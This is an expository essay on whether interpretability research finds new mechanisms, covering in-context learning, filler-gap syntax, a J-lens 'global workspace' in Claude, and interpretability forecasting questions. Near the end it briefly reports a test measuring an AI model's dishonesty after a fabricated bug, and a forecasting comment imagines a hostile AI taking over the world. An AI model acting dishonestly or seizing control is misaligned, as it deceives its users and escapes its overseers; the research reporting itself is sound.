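In in-context learning, a language model uses a few worked examples in its prompt to do a new example of the same task, without any change to its weights. Models can often do this. In 2024 Max Vladymyrov, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied a very simple form of it. Each prompt listed points (xᵢ, yᵢ), where y was a linear function of x plus random noise, and ended with an x whose y the network had to predict. Some prompts were much noisier than others, and the network had to estimate the noise level from the points.

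They used a linear transformer, which has attention layers but no MLP modules and leaves out the step that turns attention scores into percentages. In its simplest version, each layer changes every point as follows:

new x = x + a·Mx + b·y·g

new y = y + c·(g·x) + d·s·y

Here g is the sum of the yⱼxⱼ, s is the sum of the yⱼ², and M is a matrix that records how the x's vary. Training sets the numbers a, b, c and d separately for each layer.

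The term with c is ordinary gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. At the start, g is the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The layer subtracts a small step in that direction from each y, so y then holds the remaining error. The term with a speeds up the descent by rescaling x. The term with d can shrink every y according to s, which tends to be larger when the data are noisy.

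The term with b is the most unusual. It has no immediate effect on y, but it stores a copy of g in the x's for later layers. Suppose one layer uses only b and the next uses only c. In the second layer, the sum of the yⱼxⱼ has become

g + b·s·g = (1 + b·s)·g

If b is −0.05, a prompt with s = 2 gets 90% of the normal step and a prompt with s = 10 gets half. The network therefore takes a smaller fraction of the normal step when the remaining errors are large. Vladymyrov and colleagues called the whole algorithm a novel approach that combines momentum with rescaling based on noise. It matched or outperformed many reasonable alternatives.

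Momentum means that each step also includes part of the earlier steps. In Boris Polyak's version from 1964, the rule is

v = β·(previous v) + current gradient

and the next step follows v. The user normally fixes β in advance. In the linear transformer, the influence of the stored g depends on s, so it adapts to the data. But the conjugate gradient method, which Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published in 1952, also recalculates how much of the previous step to keep from the current errors. Statisticians have known since the 1950s that shrinking noisy estimates can make them more accurate.

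It seems fair to call the method new because no one has pointed to an earlier one that combines these parts in the same way, though the optimisation literature is huge and an earlier example may have been missed. One could also object that the same equations give other methods when a, b, c and d have different values, so perhaps the network found good settings more than a new idea.

The algorithm may be new, but it was found in a linear transformer, which predicts numbers from other numbers and isn't a language model. It would bear on the question about large language models only if someone found it in one. The best-known mechanism for in-context learning in real language models, the induction head, is much simpler. It is a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in the text, for example,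 the induction head predicts "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. In 1984, John Cleary and Ian Witten described a compression program that predicts text in much the same way.

### One mechanism for seven constructions

In "I know what she saw", "what" stands for the thing she saw, although it comes before "saw" and nothing follows that verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. English has many constructions like this, including questions ("Who did the man like?") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked").

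Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models handle seven of them with the same mechanism. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a single direction that controls a chosen behaviour. If u is the activation from a sentence without a gap, s is the activation from a matching sentence with one, and a is a direction of length one, the method replaces u with

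u + (s·a − u·a)·a

This copies the value along a from one sentence to the other and changes nothing else. For example, with u = (2, 1), s = (5, 7) and a = (1, 0), the result is (5, 1). Training adjusts a until the model behaves as if there were a gap, for instance by predicting a full stop rather than "him" after "liked".

The researchers trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. They worked there too, and much better than on controls such as the agreement between "boys" and "are". So the model seems to reuse one mechanism for different constructions.

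Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, checked this with a method that needs no training. They swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and found that three heads in Pythia 1B accounted for much of the model's handling of all seven constructions. Strengthening these heads improved the model's scores on tests of such sentences and of agreement across a distracting phrase, so the heads may handle long-distance grammar in general. The study found no comparable shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question.

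Their results also show that distributed alignment search can generalize poorly. The directions it learned failed on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template, even for the same construction. The shared mechanism is real, but details supported only by this method are less certain.

The shared mechanism is also old. John Robert Ross in 1967 and Noam Chomsky in 1977 treated many of these constructions together. In AI, William Woods's 1970 parsing program could keep a filler on a "hold" list until it reached the gap. Psychologists later used the same device to model how people read relative clauses.

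Boguraev and colleagues' contribution to linguistic theory is in the details of their results. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, although the usual grammatical account makes no such distinction. Transfer was also stronger from common constructions to rare ones than the reverse. Relative clauses were an exception: they were the most common construction but had little influence on the others, perhaps because they are less similar to them.

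These findings are more interesting, but partly expected. Psychologists knew by 1998 that people more readily reuse a sentence structure when the words are also the same, and some linguists had long argued that common patterns support rare ones. Nobody seems to have worked out which English constructions provide this support and which receive it, so that part may be new. But it would only add a detail to an existing theory, and it might not hold up under the kind of test that Kumon and Yanaka ran.

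### The same mechanism in different languages

In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues extended the method to fifteen languages and four models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. For example, they found the direction that controls whether an English verb is singular or plural, then used it on Italian or Bulgarian sentences. They did the same for the choice between "he" and "she" and for filler-gap dependencies, though not every language had a suitable construction for each test.

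The directions worked across languages, and worked better between languages with similar grammar. Language family alone predicted transfer poorly. Some languages were hubs, meaning that mechanisms transferred well both to and from them. These tended to be the languages most similar to all the others.

The basic idea has a direct precedent. In 2004 Robert Hartsuiker and colleagues found that Spanish–English bilinguals were more likely to use a passive sentence in English if they had just heard one in Spanish, which suggests that the two languages share some of their grammar in the mind. The new proposals are that languages with more similar grammars share more, and that hubs organise this sharing.

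Both need more evidence. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share words and pieces of words, and the study had too few languages to separate these influences. The researchers report that hubs generally didn't depend on how much training text a language had. But for the choice between "he" and "she", the correlation with training text was 0.72, and each correlation was calculated from 7 to 13 languages. The researchers call these results suggestive.

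### A hypothesis about the word "and"

The strongest syntactic candidate from 2026 is a claim about the word "and". Most English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but find "I know what she hates art and loves" odd. In 1967, Ross proposed a rule against taking a filler, such as "what", out of only one half of a phrase joined by "and". His rule correctly excludes the second sentence but wrongly excludes the first.

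Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared 25 language models with ratings from 442 people. The more acceptable people found a sentence of this kind, the more strongly the models predicted a gap, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. The three models they examined more closely processed the acceptable sentences with the ordinary filler-gap mechanism, which the unacceptable sentences blocked to varying degrees.

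They then looked for the direction responsible for the blocking. They trained it on pairs of clearly good and clearly bad sentences, and it placed sentences of middling quality roughly in between, which is encouraging. To see what else it responds to, they ran 100,000 short extracts from old books through GPT-2 and recorded each one's position along the direction at the word "and".

Boguraev and Mahowald found "and" at one end in phrases like "crept up and stolen", where the parts belong to one event, along with "to" when it expresses a purpose. The other end had "or", "nor" and the "and" that simply joins two things, as in "books and papers". They suggest that "and" has a range of meanings, from a purely logical one to one that relates events, and that the event-relating meaning makes it easier to take a filler out.

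They call this hypothesis novel but acknowledge its precedents. Ross suggested that "went to the store and bought" comes from "went to the store to buy", which fits the position of "to" very well. Susan Schmerling argued against this derivation in 1975. In 2002 Andrew Kehler proposed that a filler can leave the phrase when one half follows or causes the other, but not when the two are merely parallel.

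The remaining claim is that the difference is a matter of degree and belongs to the meaning of "and" itself. This differs from Ross, who saw a strict divide between two structures, and from Kehler, who looked at how the two halves relate. It might be different enough to count as new by the standard of Yudkowsky's remark that a slightly different notion of intervention would count.

The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one layer of GPT-2, and Boguraev and Mahowald describe this part of their analysis as qualitative and noisy. The direction may respond to something simpler, such as whether the first verb has an object. This is a serious worry because a simple classifier given only the words before "and" sorted all 16 of their training phrases correctly. The evidence would be stronger if the effect persisted after matching the verbs.

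### Is a mechanism in a model a finding about cognition?

Linguists disagree about whether language models matter to their field. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, describe three positions: that the models are irrelevant to human language, that they can replace traditional theories, and that they are useful tools for testing and improving those theories.

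Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, belong to the third camp. They treat language models as model systems, a little like geneticists' fruit flies. A model shows one way a system can learn and represent grammar, which suggests hypotheses about how the brain might do it. Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations far more precisely than on a person's neurons. Futrell and Mahowald were answering 25 commentaries, some hostile. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called the models "useless for linguistics" because they work with probabilities and strings of words, whereas human language builds hierarchical structures.

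That objection seems weak. Learning from strings doesn't prevent a system from representing structure, and the filler-gap experiments are direct evidence that models represent some. Children also learn grammar from speech that nobody has divided into phrases for them.

Other objections are harder to answer. Language models learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears. Critics also say that models learn artificial "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, although Julie Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 had more trouble with several of these than with English. Philip Resnik accepts that models show impressive linguistic behaviour, as do Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips, but they all point out that two systems can do the same task in different ways, as a pocket calculator and a child do when they add 36 and 59.

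Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make a similar argument about behaviour in general. A model that matches people's answers shows at most that its way of producing them is possible. To learn more, researchers should compare models that differ in design or training to find out which differences are needed to reproduce the human pattern. By that standard, the 25 models in the study of "and" are a good start for studying the behaviour, but a direction from a single layer of GPT-2 provides very little evidence about people.

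Suzuki and Sugawara try to settle the dispute by distinguishing explanations of how something could work from explanations of how it actually works. A language model can provide the first kind without resembling a brain. If a linguist claims that nobody could learn Ross's rule without inborn knowledge of grammar, a model that learned it without such knowledge would count against the claim. Boguraev and Mahowald admit that the models' enormous training data make this evidence less decisive. To explain how people actually do it, a model would also need to take in input similar to theirs, predict a broad range of human behaviour and share some structure with the mechanisms in the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current models don't meet these conditions.

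Their distinction also helps with novelty. A mechanism can be new to cognitive science even if no human brain uses it, since the field has always studied possible ways of thinking as well as actual ones. A mechanism that people don't share is more likely to be new, because psychologists have studied human ones for over a century. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models have something like understanding but reach it in an alien way, by running several mechanisms in parallel. Parallel paths alone don't seem very alien, though, given what Dehaene and Cohen found about exact and approximate calculation.

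Studies of syntax are likely to find old ideas. Futrell and Mahowald write that researchers who want to understand language in a model have to use concepts from linguistics or reinvent them. In distributed alignment search, for example, researchers have to choose the contrast between filler and no filler before the search can begin, so the main result can only be a mechanism for something linguists had already named. Anything new has to come from what the researchers didn't choose, such as how the difference between people and things affects transfer, or which words occur with "and".

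Chemla, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Linguistics*, suggest a different role for AI, as a colleague that helps write and compare theories. They used OpenAI's Codex to improve a theory of how pronouns refer back to earlier phrases, and Codex solved a problem that the theory's author had found difficult. A new idea could therefore come from a language model's output rather than from a study of its activations. Chemla and colleagues still expect people's judgements to decide between theories, especially for sentences that rarely appear in text.

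The same applies to the hypothesis about "and", and Boguraev and Mahowald propose a way to test it. People tend to process a sentence more easily after one with a similar structure. If the hypothesis is right, "went out and got" should have more in common with "riding up to him", which contains no "and", than with "drank whiskey and ate", which does. Nobody has yet reported the result of such an experiment.

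## A global workspace in Claude: an old theory found in a new system

In most cases so far, the researchers who found a mechanism also decided which earlier ideas it resembled. In 2026 two neuroscientists made that comparison for part of Claude, using a theory they had been developing for more than 25 years. They recognised much of what they saw, but they also identified where it differed from their theory and asked for further experiments, some of which Anthropic then ran.

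### A theory from 1988

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, which work in parallel and mostly without our noticing. In his theory, a small amount of information at any moment enters a shared "global workspace", which makes it available to all of them. For example, when you see a friend across the street, you recognise his face automatically. Once the result reaches the workspace, you can say his name, remember when you last met and decide whether to greet him, although different processors handle each of these.

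Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long connections could do this by amplifying one piece of information, keeping it active and sharing it across the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signatures of such a system. One is ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, brain activity either spreads suddenly or dies away. When the stimulus is right at the threshold, activity spreads on some trials and dies away on others, with little in between. The other is limited capacity, which explains why people absorbed in a task can miss someone in a gorilla suit.

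The theory is about which information we can report and reason with. Whether a system with a workspace also feels anything is a separate question, and the comparison with Claude doesn't depend on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that its experiments don't show whether Claude has experiences.

### Reading an activation as a list of words

Since people can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude for patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a small change to an activation in a middle layer changes the final activations. They average this effect over 1,000 short texts:

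J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

W_U is the matrix Claude itself uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The function norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which give a ranked list of tokens.

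In a toy model with two numbers per token, the final layer stores "spider" along (1, 0) and "ant" along (0, 1), and J_ℓ swaps the two numbers. A middle-layer activation of (1, 4) then becomes (4, 1), so the lens ranks "spider" first. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to (1, 4) and wrongly ranks "ant" first. Because of the swap, the direction for "spider" in this middle layer is (0, 1). Gurnee and colleagues call such a direction a J-lens vector.

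The averaging matters because a concept can have an unusual effect in a single text. If a prompt asks Claude to answer "yes" when the animal is a spider, the pattern for spiders will promote "yes". Over many texts, such effects mostly cancel out, leaving the words the pattern generally promotes.

Only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at once. The J-space consists of all the activations one can build by adding a small number of these vectors, usually up to 25, with no negative strengths. It resembles the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that each entry is labeled with a token. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

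### Report, control, reasoning and removal

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers also built patterns for whole concepts without using the lens and split each one into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically made up 6–7% of a pattern's variation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. This result is less surprising than it looks, because they had chosen the J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says.

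To test deliberate control, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although neither appeared in the output. When the model also had to concentrate on citrus fruits, the answer still appeared near the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95%.

The evidence for deliberate control is weaker than this suggests. In tests of both mental arithmetic and thinking about a concept, merely mentioning the target in the prompt brought it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the target did little to keep it out, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Calling the target irrelevant did reduce its presence, so the model has some control over what enters the J-space.

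The results on silent reasoning are harder to explain by how the lens works. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without naming it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

In a further test with 90 questions, the researchers again split the patterns into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part worked 61% of the time, and swapping the rest worked 28% of the time. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space values fixed, swapping the rest worked only 6% of the time, so most of its effect had apparently passed through the J-space too.

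One pattern can also serve several purposes. The same swap from "France" to "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But swaps at normal strength succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. They worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may not match the patterns it calculates with.

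Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, two-step questions became almost impossible for the model, and its summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. It still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment about as well as before. Its performance on math word problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps.

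Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. But they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need it. Automatic tasks would then survive the J-space's removal by definition.

A cleaner test had the model use one piece of information for several tasks. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. It then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, so it must also have represented the language somewhere outside the J-space.

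### What the theory's authors accept

Anthropic published Dehaene and Naccache's response in a collection of invited reviews, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The two neuroscientists had discussed drafts with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, so they were less independent than outside reviewers. They also have an interest in seeing their theory confirmed, but few people are better placed to notice where Claude departs from it.

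| Property | In the brain, according to the theory | In Claude | Dehaene and Naccache's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | People can put the contents into words | Swapping J-lens vectors changes the answer | Parallel |
| Broadcast | Many processors read the same contents | MLP modules amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions | Parallel |
| Routine work | Happens outside the workspace | Mostly survives removal of the J-space | Parallel |
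| Capacity | Three or four items in working memory | About 25 active vectors, but far fewer separate ideas | Limited, perhaps in a different way |
| Ignition | Sudden and all-or-none | Abrupt choice between two blended inputs | Not yet fully demonstrated |
| Location | Dedicated neurons with long connections | Directions in units that also carry other content | Different, but largely irrelevant to whether machines can be conscious |
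| Feedback loops | Keep the contents active | None within a single pass through the layers | A key difference |

The last difference may be smaller than it seems. Dehaene and Naccache point out that successive layers can do some of what repeated loops do, and that the model's output also becomes part of its input. They add that Claude has no body and keeps no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self is probably very different from ours.

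In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly equal.

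This fits the theory, but the part of the activation outside the J-space also settled on one country, only slightly later and less sharply. The abrupt choice could therefore be a general property of the network.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 items was too many, and suspected that several words often described a single idea. A test with word lists supported this. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at any moment across the layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. When the list consisted of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read only the first few. The model was presumably representing the category "animals" through many of its members.

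### The tests they asked for

Dehaene and Naccache proposed giving Claude the same tests that they use on people.

1. **The local-global test.** After hearing the sequence AAAAB many times, a listener expects the final B, although four As in a row suggest another A. People can follow the short-range pattern in their sleep, but they need awareness to learn the whole sequence. The commentary gives no result for Claude.

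2. **Trace conditioning.** People can learn without awareness that one event predicts another if the two overlap, but not if a second or two separates them. In Lindsey's version for Claude, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river", with other words in between. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impairs the prediction only when there is a gap. A gap should matter less to Claude than to a person, because its attention mechanism can look directly at any earlier word. That makes the result interesting, but also harder to interpret.

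3. **Inclusion and exclusion.** A prompt mentions croissants and the Louvre, and the model has to name either the country or any other country. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the first task, but made the model fail the second about five times as often. Claude apparently needs the early representation to avoid saying "France", but not to say it.

4. **Error monitoring.** Dehaene and Naccache wanted to know whether the J-space registers mistakes and uncertainty. When Claude had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, the concept usually appeared in the lens anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. In the version of the model without training as an assistant, the figure was 30%. The commentary treats this as something like error detection. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because the instruction itself could have produced the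 word.

The third result is probably the most useful for the theory, because it separates two uses of the same concept. The other results could still have simpler explanations.

### A workspace, or just working memory?

In another commentary in the collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, split the claim into three. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace of the kind Baars described, connecting separate specialised modules.

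Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. The third still lacks an important part, because nobody has shown that the rest of Claude consists of separate modules. They also warn that the lens picks out vectors with large effects on later words, so the vectors' unusually wide influence may not be surprising.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. *J-Space*, an explanatory article from Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model. The basic finding is therefore not unique to Claude, but Nanda isn't convinced of all the finer details of the J-space's structure and doubts they will all hold in other models.

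He also explains the finding without mentioning consciousness. A model that works in several steps has to store intermediate results somewhere. If many parts of the network use the concept of basketball, reading it from the same direction is efficient, much as programmers give different parts of a program a common interface. This account explains the results on silent reasoning quite well and requires only a working memory, which is an even older idea than the global workspace.

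### Are the details new?

The organisation as a whole is a rediscovery, since it was already familiar in both psychology and AI. In the 1970s the speech-recognition program Hearsay-II had independent modules that read and wrote guesses on a shared "blackboard", and Baars drew on such systems. By the early 2000s Stan Franklin's group had built IDA, a program based on Baars's theory that helped assign US Navy sailors to new jobs.

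A language model had developed a workspace of this kind, or something close to it, without anyone designing it. This was a new finding about language models, though not a new theory. Butlin and colleagues say that neither they nor Anthropic expected these results, although Nanda already suspected that models had a shared store for intermediate results.

Only the details might pass the 2006 test, but several of them have clear precedents. By the 1980s researchers were storing many concepts in the same units of a network and knew that a stack of layers could imitate a limited number of loops.

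The most promising detail is that Claude's silent reasoning uses the same directions that prepare it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested a consequence of this by training Haiku 4.5 on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They didn't train it to behave differently in the task itself. In a test where the transcript already contained a fabricated software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. When they removed the J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

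That is a specific mechanism, and it led to a prediction that most people probably wouldn't have made. Yudkowsky told one trader that a slightly different notion of intervention would count as new. If so, this arguably should too.

This idea also has precedents. Lev Vygotsky argued in 1934 that children's speech to themselves becomes silent thought, and in 1971 Donald Meichenbaum and Joseph Goodman trained impulsive children to control themselves by talking themselves through tasks, first aloud and then silently. The children practised the self-talk during the tasks, whereas Haiku learned its reflections as answers to a question that no one asked. That difference seems real, but it may be too small to make the idea new.

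The J-space also explains little about how Claude talks like a person, the ability Yudkowsky gave as his example. Claude remains fluent without it, so most of what makes ordinary conversation possible must lie elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how a concept gets into the J-space. That process could well involve a new idea, but nobody can yet describe it.

For now, the details don't seem to be enough to make the pattern new to cognitive science. They add a plausible mechanism to an old theory, and the most distinctive part is close to older ideas about inner speech. A precise account of how Claude selects the contents of its workspace could change that.

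### Could the lens find a concept without a word?

It is also hard to tell how far Claude's workspace consists of words, because the lens has one vector for each token and can't show anything else. Even a word like "blackmail" doesn't appear in full, because the model's vocabulary splits it into pieces and the lens shows only "black".

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. One, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words, including words made of several tokens. For each word, Claude writes passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers average the model's activations at that point and subtract what is common to other words, and with the resulting lens they find "blackmail".

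The oracle lens uses a second model to propose short phrases, such as "personal leverage over him" for the activation at an innocuous word in an email. Phrases can describe concepts that have no name, as a sentence can describe *jeong*. But the second model can only produce phrases that people might write, so it brings back the bias towards existing vocabulary.

With the original lens, a concept without a name would probably appear as several familiar words. *Jeong* might appear as "love", "friend" and "years", which a reader could easily mistake for three separate thoughts because the lens doesn't show how the words in its list are related. This would make it hard to detect new combinations of familiar concepts, which are probably the most likely kind of new idea.

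A single word can also be a misleading label for a pattern. Nanda found preliminary evidence that, in Qwen, Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" become active on ambiguous sentences and affect how the model processes them. The characters may mark a step in interpreting a sentence rather than stand for the question itself. Testing this would require changing the pattern and seeing which interpretation the model uses.

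Some lens readings make no sense to anyone. They could be noise, or they could reflect concepts without a single-token name, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell which.

The researchers' work suggests a way to search without starting from words. They measured how strongly the MLP modules amplify each feature of an SAE. In the early workspace layers, the features that the lens reads most sharply were amplified even more than the J-lens vectors, which suggests that the vectors only approximate the directions Claude uses. Features that the lens reads poorly typically received no special amplification, and many of those they examined tracked routine matters such as page numbers. One could look for exceptions that the model amplifies strongly but the lens can't match to a clear word, then test whether they matter for silent reasoning.

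## Writing a forecasting question on interpretability that can be settled

If a search like that found a strong candidate, people could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the candidate settled Yudkowsky's question. Better wording could prevent some of these disputes. Forecasters have written questions about interpretability for several years, and their mistakes are a good guide to what a question about novelty has to specify.

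### Casper's ten forecasts

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, a frequent critic of interpretability research, published ten forecasts about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would contain. He scored that paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton and colleagues, in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day it appeared. The paper received 1 − p points for doing something he had given probability p, and −p points for not doing it.

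| Forecast | p | Did it happen? | Casper's points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People find the features coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Edits using hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE beats standard methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
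| The SAE removes abilities missing from its training data | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| The same for a behaviour that wasn't | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Detecting unusual inputs that the SAE rebuilds badly | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Training against disturbances to the SAE's features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
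| Arbitrary edits to the model | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 3.74 | 3 | −0.74 | 0.2226 |

The total of −0.74 is the number of things the paper did (3) minus the number Casper expected (3.74), so he was scoring the paper rather than his own forecasts. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Casper's Brier score was 0.022, which is excellent.

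His formula would be a poor way to judge a forecaster because errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen and 10% to one that did would get −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, the same as a perfect forecaster, even though their Brier score would be 0.81 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. But if the ten events were independent, his own probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the seven unlikely ones would happen. Luck alone could therefore easily explain the shortfall of 0.74.

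The total also depended on a judgement call. Casper decided that Anthropic's experiments with safety-related features counted as a demonstration of a useful type of task, but not as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because nobody had shown that the method could compete with alternatives. He had mentioned competitiveness in his explanation of that forecast, though not in its opening description. If he had counted the experiments as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, the total would have been +0.26 and the paper would have beaten his expectations.

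One reader asked why Anthropic's steering examples didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers hadn't compared steering with other methods, and that a fair test would start with a fixed list of edits, such as those of Meng and colleagues, instead of whatever edits the available features made easy.

### What counts as the next paper

In October 2024 Casper made eight new forecasts about what the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would do. The probabilities added up to 165%, which is possible because one paper can do several of the eight things, so he expected the paper to do 1.65 of them on average.

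Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that his team would probably publish any one of these results in a separate paper. The contents of the "next" paper would then depend on how a team divided its work, so he recommended forecasting whether each result would appear by a certain date.

He was right, as Casper's own scoring shows. A team that achieved three of the eight results would earn 3 − 1.65 = 1.35 points if it published them in a single paper. If it published one result in each of three papers, the first paper would earn 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, although the research was the same. Casper stood by his total but promised not to complain if the next paper did only one thing and did it really well. Another commenter pointed out that the forecasts also gave no date for the progress.

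Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* had already set a deadline for the ten earlier forecasts, giving the whole field until 26 May 2025. The model had to be roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, meaning at most 20 points below it on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Anthropic released stronger models under the same name during that year, so the question should have given the version number.

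The question's creator presumed that the answer was NO, invited objections and settled it that way in June 2025. The deadline worked, but combining ten forecasts into one threshold discarded most of the information. Three of the ten had already happened, so a YES required at least five of the other seven. Even if each of the seven had an independent 50% chance, five or more would happen only 23% of the time. The answer would also be NO whether the field achieved none of the seven or four of them.

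### Beating a baseline

Neel Nanda asked whether, within a year, anyone would successfully use SAEs or a similar technique on a "downstream task" and beat the baselines, meaning the other methods for the same task. Traders put the chance at 63% when Casper made his second set of forecasts. Casper praised the question's rules and thought 63% was too low.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, later gave a good definition of a downstream task: one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Detecting harmful requests qualifies, but finding cleaner features doesn't. The definition leaves open how many tasks a method has to win and how important they must be. SAEs lost to an ordinary probe at detecting harmful requests, but SAE probes beat ordinary ones on a small share of the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues tried. If a single win is enough, the question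 would seem to resolve YES, although anyone who tries over a hundred tasks should expect to win a few by luck. Smith and colleagues also mention a few successes against clear baselines, but regard most of them as niche or contrived.

The choice of baseline matters just as much, and researchers may later find a better one. Marks gives an example from his own research, which used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. If the first result had settled a forecast as YES, someone would have had to decide whether the second changed that answer.

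Results can also change in favour of SAEs. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering a model's output, SAEs did worse than a set of simple methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that, with better selection and labelling of features, SAEs can perform about as well as LoRA, a widely used way to retrain a model with little compute. The title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but in the case of LoRA the result only roughly matches the baseline. It was also published too late to count for a one-year question from 2024.

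### Solved, understood or merely started

Other questions cover the progress of the whole field. The interpretability researcher Leo Gao asked whether ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a model completely, would succeed by 2028. A commenter asked how he would settle the question if a hostile AI took over the world and then solved interpretability for itself. Gao hadn't considered this when he wrote the question, and replied that he would cancel it or perhaps settle it as NO. He would count work done largely by AI assistants as a YES, but would probably cancel the question if AI solved interpretability only after people had safely built superintelligent AI without it.

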